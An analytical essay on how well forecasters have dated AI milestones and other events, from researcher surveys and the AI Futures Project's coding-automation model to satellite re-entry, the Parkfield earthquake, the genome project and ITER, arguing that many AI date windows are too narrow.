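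He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can be closer to high ones than they look.

Both mistakes biased his forecasts toward being too slow. There is less evidence about his windows. The outcome fell inside the window for three of his five LEAP forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Even a calibrated forecaster with 80% windows would have three or fewer of five outcomes fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

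Todd's list also leans towards tests and revenue, where AI has done very well. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any. So people underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, even at lead times of a year or two, but their forecasts of its economic effects have been right so far.

### Dates from surveys of AI researchers

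Surveys of AI researchers ask about much longer lead times, and the answers depend heavily on wording. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when machines would outperform people. She put the question in two ways, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). One version asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. The median answer was 2061 to the first and 2138 to the second.

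Later surveys found the same kind of gap. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked some about tasks and the rest about occupations. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A year earlier, they had been 2060 and 2164.

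Researchers predicted that full automation of labour would become possible 69 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second date has no obvious reason to be later, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Alexander's explanation, that many researchers had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot, seems more likely than the one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. The question asked when occupations could be automated, not when they would be, so the time companies take to adopt the machines should not affect the answer.

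The exact year also depends on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls. The year 2047 is therefore partly a product of the method, and the difference between 2047 and, say, 2050 is not meaningful.

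We can check forecasts for nearer milestones. Alexander graded the 2016 survey on the milestones that had come due by 2023, such as writing a high school history essay. Half had come earlier than the median forecast and half later. Only one fell outside the experts' window: beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done.

Grace's 2022 survey did far worse. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had met nine milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. Eight came before the date by which the experts had given them even a 10% chance. AI had already met some of them when the experts answered. For example, the experts expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five more three months after the survey, and the experts had expected those to take between 4 and 10 years.

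Experts got worse as the events came closer, which is a little odd. Alexander suspects that people choose a lead time that sounds right for how hard a task seems, so they would say something moderately hard is five to ten years away whether you asked in 2016 or in 2022. Across all 32 milestones, the typical forecast moved three years later during the six years between the surveys. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because several tasks happened to be about as far away as they seemed.

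The largest miss so far is in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a leading open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, some 30 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these prize problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

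Forecasters who answered a few months later did not do much better. In August 2025, Todd gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast scores much better, at 0.16, but the question was easier and had 13 more years to run. It would also have given planners little reason to prepare for 2026.

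### What the AI record shows about bias and width

The evidence for bias is strong. Most AI forecasts scored since 2022 predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did, at lead times from a few months to 30 years. But the bias may not be permanent. The dates in the 2016 survey were too early about as often as they were too late, and on PredictionBook and Metaculus, forecasters' usual mistake on long-range questions was to expect things too soon. Anyone who now moves every AI date earlier by a fixed amount is assuming that forecasters will err in the same direction over the next few years as they did over the last few.

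The evidence for overprecision is more mixed. The windows in the 2016 survey were wide enough, and those in the 2022 survey were clearly too narrow. But a single product reached five of the nine 2022 milestones, so the eight misses are more like one or two independent surprises. The 2054 median for mathematics doesn't by itself show how wide the forecast was, because someone with that median could still have put a 10% chance on the next two years.

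Still, a wider window would have helped even the forecasters whose central estimates were too low. LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026. If it had doubled half as often as they expected, it would have reached about 2.3 hours, and if it had doubled twice as often, about 7.7. A forecaster could have kept the median at 3.4 hours and given a window of 2.3 to 7.7 hours. In October, Todd thought AI was on course for about 6 hours, nearly double the experts' median but within that window.

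## Which past forecasts narrowed for good reason?

AI forecasting has too short a record to show which narrow windows were justified, but forecasters in other fields have made dated forecasts for decades, and most of the outcomes are known. In each pair of cases below, one group of forecasters had good evidence for a narrower window or an exact date, and the other had much less evidence than it seemed to have.

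### A falling satellite and a Californian earthquake

In February 2024, a defunct European satellite called ERS-2 was falling out of orbit, and nobody could steer it. The European Space Agency's blog *ERS-2 reentry live updates* (2024) gave a series of forecasts of when the satellite would re-enter the atmosphere. It re-entered at 17:17 UTC on 21 February.

| Forecast published | Predicted time (UTC) | Window | Error |
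|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February, morning | 20 February, 02:39 | ±63 hours | 39 hours |
| 14 February | 21 February, 02:34 | ±31 hours | 15 hours |
| 18 February | 21 February, 15:08 | ±19 hours | 2 hours |
| 20 February, evening | 21 February, 16:32 | ±4.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 21 February, midday | 21 February, 15:41 | ±1.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 21 February, late afternoon | 21 February, 17:05 | ±0.55 hours | 12 minutes |

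ESA published 17 windows in this form, and 15 of them contained the actual time. The last window was less than a hundredth as wide as the first. ESA could track the satellite's altitude and knew it would break up at about 80 km. The main unknown was the density of the air, which determines how quickly drag pulls a satellite down.

ESA extended each window by about 20% of the remaining time in both directions. The windows therefore shrank because errors had less time to build up, as in the earlier builder example, not because ESA was getting better at forecasting.

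The 20% figure had a long record behind it. In *Assessing the Risk and the Uncertainty Affecting the Uncontrolled Re-entry* (2017), Pardini and Anselmo checked 316 predictions from 20 test campaigns held since 1998. They found that 89% of the predictions were within 20%. The average error was 9.7% of the remaining time, but it rose to about 15% in the last six hours. Overall, 9% of the windows missed the re-entry, but in the last two days 13% did. For their last three campaigns, they used a rule that widened the windows from ±20% of the remaining time to ±30% over the final days.

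Some of the re-entry forecasters' largest errors were for a satellite called GOCE. Its control system kept it pointed so as to reduce drag. The forecasters expected this system to fail well before re-entry, but it kept working all the way down, so their usual methods didn't apply.

Seismologists had much less evidence at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast the next one for the start of 1988, with a 95% window of 5.2 years on either side. It was the first earthquake prediction that the US government's expert council approved, according to USGS's *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993). The window closed in 1993 without such an earthquake,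 and the next one came in September 2004.

The gaps between the earlier earthquakes had been 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, so a window only ten years wide is surprising. Bakun and Lindh got such a narrow window by leaving the 1934 earthquake out of their calculation. They argued that it had come about a decade early, perhaps because a smaller shock set it off, and that the 1966 earthquake was back on schedule. They also assumed that the fault had to give way once stress reached a fixed limit, so their model allowed for early earthquakes but not late ones.

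A reader in 1985 could have found both of these choices in the published article and redone the calculation with all five gaps. Treating the gaps as draws from a bell curve still gives a central date of 1988, but the 95% window extends about 22 years on either side. That window runs until 2010 and includes the actual earthquake.

Better instruments would not have justified the narrow window. Bakun and Lindh described strainmeters that could detect changes of about one part in a billion over a few hours, but nobody knew how much strain the fault could take, so the forecast had no known threshold like the satellite's 80 km.

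### The human genome and a fusion reactor

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year programme, due to finish in 2005. *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), a press release from the US government's genome institute (NHGRI), announced a new target of the end of 2003. The project finished in April 2003.

The Human Genome Project's progress was easy to measure. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, and public databases held 180 million bases of human DNA in September 1998. The project had met or beaten all its earlier goals. Its previous five-year plan had called for 80 million bases, mostly from other species, and by 1998 the databases held over three times that many.

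The new date was still risky. The project had about 6% of the sequence and a little over five years to produce the rest. That required about 540 million bases a year, three times what it had produced in its whole history. NHGRI said the plan required a capacity of at least 500 million bases a year by the end of 2003. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, the project exceeded 1,400 million bases a year by November 2002, at under 9 cents a base instead of the planned 25.

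The project could speed up because sequencing is repetitive work, so more money and better machines produce more sequence. It also had a reason to speed up, because two companies had announced in 1998 that they would sequence the genome themselves. The institute's director, Francis Collins, admitted in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) that this had a "crystallizing effect". *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits competition from one of the companies, Celera, with a large increase in the project's resources. The 2003 date was therefore partly a forecast and partly a decision to spend enough to meet it. A reader in 1998 had good reason to take the date seriously, but not to be sure of it.

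Some of the project's advisers worried that in 2003 it might call whatever it had "finished". The plan therefore excluded in advance some stretches of DNA that were very hard to sequence. The goal was to sequence 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome to 99.99% accuracy, and the project sequenced 99% of that part to this standard. Without a definition set in advance, it would have been hard to tell whether the project had met its date or lowered its standard.

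ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, also had a detailed plan and a list of steps. Its first big milestone, originally set for 2016, was "first plasma", a brief test in which the machine would create the hot, electrically charged gas that fusion requires. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives the later dates.

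| Announced in | Planned start | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 years |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years |

Over 13 years of work on ITER, the estimated time left grew by two years. A sound forecast can keep putting an event ten years away if the event depends on one lucky discovery, but ITER is built in steps, so the time left should shrink as its builders complete them.

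The 2016 date was also more exact than the ones before it. ITER's *It's now official* (2016) named a month, December 2025, and called the schedule "challenging but technically achievable". Readers already had good reason to doubt the date. Physics World reported that two outside reviews had found the schedule made no allowance for unexpected problems, and that one of them, by the US Department of Energy, called the date unrealistic. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, now says it had been clear since 2020 that the project would miss 2025. ITER did not publish a replacement until 2024.

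The last row of the table exaggerates the delay because the milestone changed. ITER (2024) plans to start in 2034 with a more complete machine, followed by 27 months of research, instead of the brief test once planned for 2025. The delays are smaller for milestones that appear in both plans. Full plasma current moved from 2033 to 2036, and the first use of real fusion fuel moved from 2035 to 2039.

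### Chess computers and driverless cars

In 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He had almost no measurements to go on, and he was about 30 years too early.

By the 1980s forecasters had much better evidence, because the best chess programs were playing in tournaments and earning ratings on the same scale as people. Belle, built at Bell Labs, was rated about 2250 in 1983. Deep Thought, built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, was rated about 2550 by 1989. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, was at about 2800, so a forecaster who assumed that programs would keep gaining 50 points a year would have expected one to catch him around 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, lost a match to him in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997.

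The simple extrapolation, made five years ahead, was off by three years. The ratings were good evidence that a computer would win in the 1990s, but not good enough to predict the exact year.

Driverless cars had no such scale. In October 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. General Motors planned to start a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2019 but postponed it that July. None of the three happened on time. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

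Companies could count the miles their cars had driven and how often a human had to take over, but neither number showed how close a car was to being safe enough. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, but Waymo had driven only about 20 million by early 2020. A reader of these forecasts who asked in 2016 what measurement would show that the cars were ready would probably not have got a clear answer.

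### Do errors shrink as fast as the time left?

The best systematic evidence on technology forecasts is about costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past year, they calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and forecast future costs by assuming that rate would continue. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts with actual costs up to 20 years later.

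They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks don't cancel out afterwards. If τ is the lead time in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, then

expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

with errors measured in units of the technology's typical yearly shock. The τ term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. The factor in front allows for having to estimate the size of a typical shock from the same few years.

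The typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead with five years of data, and about four times with 16 years. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but they grew with lead time much as the formula predicts.

We can roughly convert these errors into dates. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year. Under their full method, which allows for runs of good and bad years, the standard deviation of a price forecast ten years ahead is about a factor of two, or about seven years of progress at the usual pace. Two years ahead, it is about 2.6 years of progress.

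So when the time left falls from ten years to two, a fifth of what it was, the uncertainty falls only to a bit over a third of its earlier size. If forecasters of solar prices narrowed their windows in proportion to the time left, as ESA did, they would become overconfident as the date approached.

Farmer and Lafond studied only technologies that were clearly improving and left out 13 others, including nuclear power. Nuclear power's costs had risen two- or threefold, and for decades forecasts of them were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Someone who has to guess which technologies will keep improving therefore faces more uncertainty than the formula implies.

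Two methods can agree and both be wrong. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with one that predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement was little evidence that either was right. The same may be true of the three methods that gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder.

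Software managers have often assumed that their estimates become more accurate over the life of a project, even relative to the work left. This idea is called the cone of uncertainty and is usually shown as a chart of narrowing errors. Construx's *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019) says the chart shows errors found in estimates made by skilled people. But Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty* traces the chart to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, where a footnote says the ranges were "determined subjectively".

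Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, tested the idea with records from Landmark Graphics, a software company where he worked. Across more than one hundred commercial projects, the range of error relative to the remaining time was nearly the same from start to finish. For example, if a team's remaining work typically took one to three times as long as estimated at the start, about the same was true near the end. Other companies may do better, since Little's data came from only one. But his result makes it risky to trust a team's late estimates more than its early ones, except to the extent that less time remains.

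### AI dates that stayed the same distance away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, the oldest from the 1950s. They found some support for the common joke that such AI is always about 20 years away. Of the predictions, 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

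The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering of expert predictions "weak evidence", which seems right. They found 34% of predictions in one ten-year range, compared with the 20% expected if predictions were spread evenly over the next 50 years. The 95 predictions came from a search of the literature, so people who thought AI was too far off to date may be missing. Armstrong also had to reduce each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint when someone gave a range, and counted some dates for superintelligent or slightly less than human-level AI as dates for human-level AI. We therefore can't tell from the data whether anyone's window was too narrow.

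The clustering also doesn't prove the experts were irrational, because AI might have depended on discoveries that could come at any time. Their wide disagreement is stronger evidence against them, since their predictions were often 50 years apart and most must have been far off, whatever the right answer.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", where progress comes from large amounts of work, from "insight", where it needs a new idea. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind. As an example of insight, they asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was then over 150 years old. They took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. Many of the predictions they studied assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough. This treats AI as pure grind, and the predictors often gave no reason to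 think it wouldn't need new ideas.

### What the better forecasts had in common

In the better cases, forecasters were measuring something that had to reach a known level before the event could happen: a satellite's altitude, the number of bases sequenced in the genome, or a chess program's rating. Forecasters at Parkfield had excellent measurements but didn't know the level at which an earthquake would happen. The driverless car companies had neither a good measure nor an agreed standard.

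The process connecting the measurement to the event also has to stay roughly the same, or change in ways the forecaster can allow for. In the mid-1980s the biologist David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this about right for 1985 technology. But he wrongly treated the speed of sequencing as fixed when it was improving quickly.

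The biggest difference may be how often forecasters could check their errors. Large objects fall out of orbit uncontrolled about once a week, so Pardini and Anselmo could find out that their windows near the end were too narrow and widen them. Earthquakes came to Parkfield about once every 22 years, so Bakun and Lindh could not have tested their window on many of them, even over a career. ITER's planners got feedback each time they missed a date, but in 2016 they still left no room for further problems.

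These conclusions come from cases whose outcomes we already know, which makes the good forecasts look more obviously good than they were. If Parkfield had a constant chance of about 1 in 22 of an earthquake each year, there was still a nearly 30% chance that one would strike before the forecast window closed. Had that happened, the Parkfield forecast might now be a famous success, though the reasoning would have been just as weak. Missing by ten minutes doesn't make ESA's midday window on 21 February a bad forecast. If Congress had cut the genome project's budget, the project could have finished in 2005, and its plan would look like one more optimistic one.

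Pardini and Anselmo's study is less exposed to this problem because they counted all their predictions, including the inaccurate ones. Another safeguard is to judge a forecast before the outcome is known, which is still possible for ITER's latest date. Barabaschi (2025) reports that over two years the project performed with "unprecedented schedule and cost efficiency". If that continues, the forecast time left should fall by a year every year. At the end of 2026 it is about eight years, the same as in 2011.

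## Can a model give a more exact date than its inputs support?

The better forecasts in other fields followed a measured quantity towards a known level. The AI Futures Project's simplest model of August 2026 takes a similar approach with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. But nobody has measured coding uplift well, and the level it has to reach is partly a guess.

### How each input moves the date

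The model has three inputs and one formula:

months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(threshold uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's middle estimates give May 2028. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the other two stay the same.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
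|---|---|---|
| None (5 months, 20x threshold, 2x today) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | late 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | autumn 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 | spring 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 | autumn 2028 |

The threshold affects the date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, because it requires less than one extra doubling. An error of one week in the doubling time moves the date by about a month, because the error is repeated with each doubling.

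The forecast date depends on how far present uplift is from 1. Both 1.04x and 1.2x mean that AI helps a little, but 1.2x is five times as far from 1, so the two dates are almost a year apart. Near Kokotajlo's estimate, changing the uplift from 2x to 2.15x moves the date by a month. To justify naming a month, a forecaster would have to know present uplift at least that precisely, but the published estimates range from 1.04x to 4x.

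### Why experiments and surveys disagree about uplift

The low estimates come from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on it. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time with AI, making them 1.04 times as fast. Ten who had also taken part in an earlier METR experiment took 18% less time, making them about 1.2 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown.

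METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for this selection using assumptions chosen to push the estimate up. It still found a speed-up of only about 20%, though no adjustment can recover the times for tasks that nobody submitted.

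The experiment is also out of date if uplift grows as fast as it does in the model. If its results describe November 2025, an uplift of 1.2x would have grown to about 1.7x by August 2026. Starting the model from 1.2x in November 2025 gives August 2028, only three months after Kokotajlo's date. The spring 2029 date in the table assumes that AI tools had not improved since the experiment.

The 4x estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic technical staff about Mythos Preview. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x compared with having no AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complains that Anthropic didn't publish the survey question, because "uplift" can mean several things. One meaning is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. Another is how much faster everyone would have to work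 without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. The first is usually larger, because people with AI do many tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

Greenblatt's estimate in the second sense was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If he came to believe it was 4x, he would shorten his median time to the Automated Coder from about four years to 1.3 years.

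A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) supports his distinction. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, because programmers in METR's early 2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey.

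Evidence from finished code suggests uplift at AI companies is well above the experimental figures. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this increase into several standard economic models, and all estimated researchers' uplift at more than 2x. He assumed the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken by hand. On 8% of the days when someone contributed, the estimate was more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

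Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable middle value, but he got it by weighing sources that measure different things. Someone else could weigh the same sources and choose 1.5x or 3x, which give dates ten months apart.

### Where the doubling time comes from

The doubling time rests on even less evidence. Lifland and colleagues begin with two Anthropic surveys, which gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings at roughly 2 months each. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so they recalculated as if it had come out when the trend predicted, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised this to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had a sense that uplift was growing more slowly. His adjustment alone moved the date by more than six months.

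The two surveys are hard to compare. For the earlier one, Anthropic asked seven researchers, and six gave numbers, from 15% to about 100%. AI Futures Project notes in a footnote that Anthropic chose the researchers from its heaviest users of Claude Code, and that the 1.25x is a median while the 4x is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the six earlier answers is about 1.35x. Using that instead of the median would lengthen the 3.5-month doubling time to about 4 months and move the date by two months.

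The project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate uplift, but argues that this matters only if the bias is growing. That is right if staff exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor each time, because the factor cancels. But the people surveyed and the averaging method changed between surveys, so the bias could easily have changed too.

METR's survey suggests slower growth. Its median respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, which is a doubling time of about 7 months. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. With the other inputs unchanged, a 7-month doubling time gives a forecast of early 2029, and the slower rate gives late 2033. Most of the respondents don't work at leading AI companies, and they may be underestimating progress, as most AI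 forecasters have recently. Still, the forecast depends heavily on a growth rate that hardly anyone has measured. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would help measure it.

Taking Anthropic's surveys at face value gives an even less believable date. An uplift of 4x in April 2026 and a doubling time of 2 months would have put the Automated Coder in September 2026. None of the project's three forecasters gave it more than about a 10% chance of arriving before 2027. They were right to adjust the survey results, but much of the final date therefore comes from those adjustments.

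### What a simulation leaves out

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can run the model thousands of times with different values. Suppose the 80% ranges are 3 to 8.3 months for the doubling time, 1.4x to 3.5x for present uplift and 12x to 34x for the threshold. These ranges are invented but seem fairly modest given the evidence. If the inputs vary independently, and errors by the same factor in either direction are equally likely, 80% of the runs give dates between July 2027 and October 2029. The model's answer is then a window about 28 months wide, with May 2028 near the middle.

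The same exercise shows that the doubling time is the input most worth measuring. If the forecaster learned that it was exactly 5 months, the window would shrink from 28 months to about 15. Learning that present uplift was exactly 2x would shrink it only to 24 months.

All of these runs assume that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. The date would move from May 2028 to January 2029 if each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, or to February 2028 if each took 10% less time than the one before. A simulation can allow for uncertainty about the parameters, but it leaves out uncertainty about the form of the model unless someone gives probabilities to alternative forms.

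The AI Futures Project prefers uplift to METR time horizons partly because the shape of the curve affects the forecast less. Uplift has only about four doublings to go, so making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before shortens the wait by three months. If a time horizon needed 12 doublings at 5 months each, the same change would cut the wait from 60 months to 36.

A more basic assumption is that a 20x uplift means a company could do without its programmers. One reader of the August update objected that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work independently. The objection has some force, because if AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, uplift would be 20x, but without people the last 5% would never get done. A company in that position would not prefer losing its programmers to losing its AIs.

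The project's full model avoids this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That may well be true, but the Automated Coder's arrival date depends on when AI can do the last few tasks, and the uplift data don't show when that will be. Halstead raises a related worry that AI's reliability or alignment could improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit uplift.

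A forecaster who is unsure which model is right has to add the variance between the models' mean dates to the average variance within the models, according to the law of total variance. Suppose two models seem equally plausible, each with a standard deviation of 12 months, and their mean dates are 27 months apart. The combined standard deviation is about 18 months, so someone who simulates only one model will get a window that is much too narrow.

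### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* models

A gap of 27 months between models is realistic. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. These models forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several errors. Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few smaller ones, moved one model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

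The largest error that titotal found was in the code for how much AI speeds up its own development. The model started with a speed-up of about 1.1x, ended with 8.5x, and interpolated between them. Lifland meant to interpolate the speed-up minus one, which gives 1.87x at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the speed-up itself, which gives 3.06x. Research in the model therefore sped up too early. Fixing this error made the median date nine months later.

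Simulating the model many times could not have revealed the error, because every run used the same code. titotal found the error by running the model backwards. For earlier years, the model gave speed-ups below 1, which would mean that AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI. AI Futures Project agrees that it should have looked at backward runs before publishing.

titotal's main objection was to the shape of the curve. The model gave 45% weight to a version in which each doubling of the METR time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, take the total to no more than

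4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months whatever its starting value, even before allowing for AI speeding up research. An AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because an AI that is further behind would be on an earlier, slower part of the curve. It also argued that the horizon must become infinite at some point, since an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit. Both replies are sensible, but the second doesn't show that the horizon will become infinite within four years. In this version of the model, that deadline comes almost entirely from the 4.5 months and the 10%. When Lifland later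 estimated the 10% figure from his intuitions about which tasks are harder, he got about 7% for short tasks and 30% for long ones.

titotal also drew several curves through METR's past results. Two of them fitted the data about equally well, but one had the horizon becoming infinite by 2030 while the other had it reaching a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that many different curves fit. No amount of care in estimating one curve's parameters would capture that disagreement.

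titotal and the project still disagree about whether to use such models at all. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or testing behind it, and declined to offer another forecast. The project answers that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This seems like a sound defence of building models, but it doesn't justify the narrow date ranges that a flawed model produces.

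The critique doesn't show that later dates are generally safer, because errors in a model can move the date either way. In the project's example, correcting errors in some key inputs to another well-known model of AI progress moves its median from around 2040 to around 2030. Allowing for unknown errors should therefore mostly mean a wider window. Lifland did also push his dates later. With his inputs, the two *AI 2027* models gave August 2027 and December 2028, but his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

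*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the median date for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the *AI 2027* models did, mostly because it better modeled how AI speeds up research. The changes to the model had a bigger effect than all the new evidence since April. Until the August 2026 update, the new model also left out the time it takes to retrain AIs with improved methods. Changes this large are a reason to doubt any date range that accounts only for uncertainty in the inputs.

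### When three methods give the same date

In August 2026, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had chosen the inputs without calculating what they would imply. How much more certain this agreement should make him depends on how far the three methods share the same errors.

Suppose each method's errors have a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r. The error in the average of k methods then has a variance of

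s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

The average of three independent methods has a standard deviation 58% as large as that of a single method. If the correlation between methods is 0.8, the figure is 93%, and even an unlimited number of methods with that correlation would only bring it down to 89%.

Each of the AI Futures Project's three methods sets only the level of capability required. The same larger model then turns that level into a date, using the same forecasts of computing power and staff numbers and the same account of how AI speeds up research. If computing power grows more slowly than expected, all three dates will be too early. Halstead notes that nobody had updated some of these data since December 2025. When the project left out the time needed to retrain AIs, comparing the three methods could not have exposed the mistake.

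Many of the judgements also come from the same person. Each method needs a threshold that nobody has observed (a time horizon, an uplift or a level of revenue) and a guess about whether recent growth will last. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold. Revenue takes 12 months to rise by a factor of ten at the tenfold rate and 17 months at the fivefold rate. Someone who expects fast progress will tend to make generous guesses for all three methods, even without looking at the results. The forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

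Close agreement between methods can be a sign that they share errors, as well as a reason to trust their average. If each method's errors have a standard deviation of 24 months, three independent methods will land within six months of one another less than 2% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, this will happen about 8% of the time.

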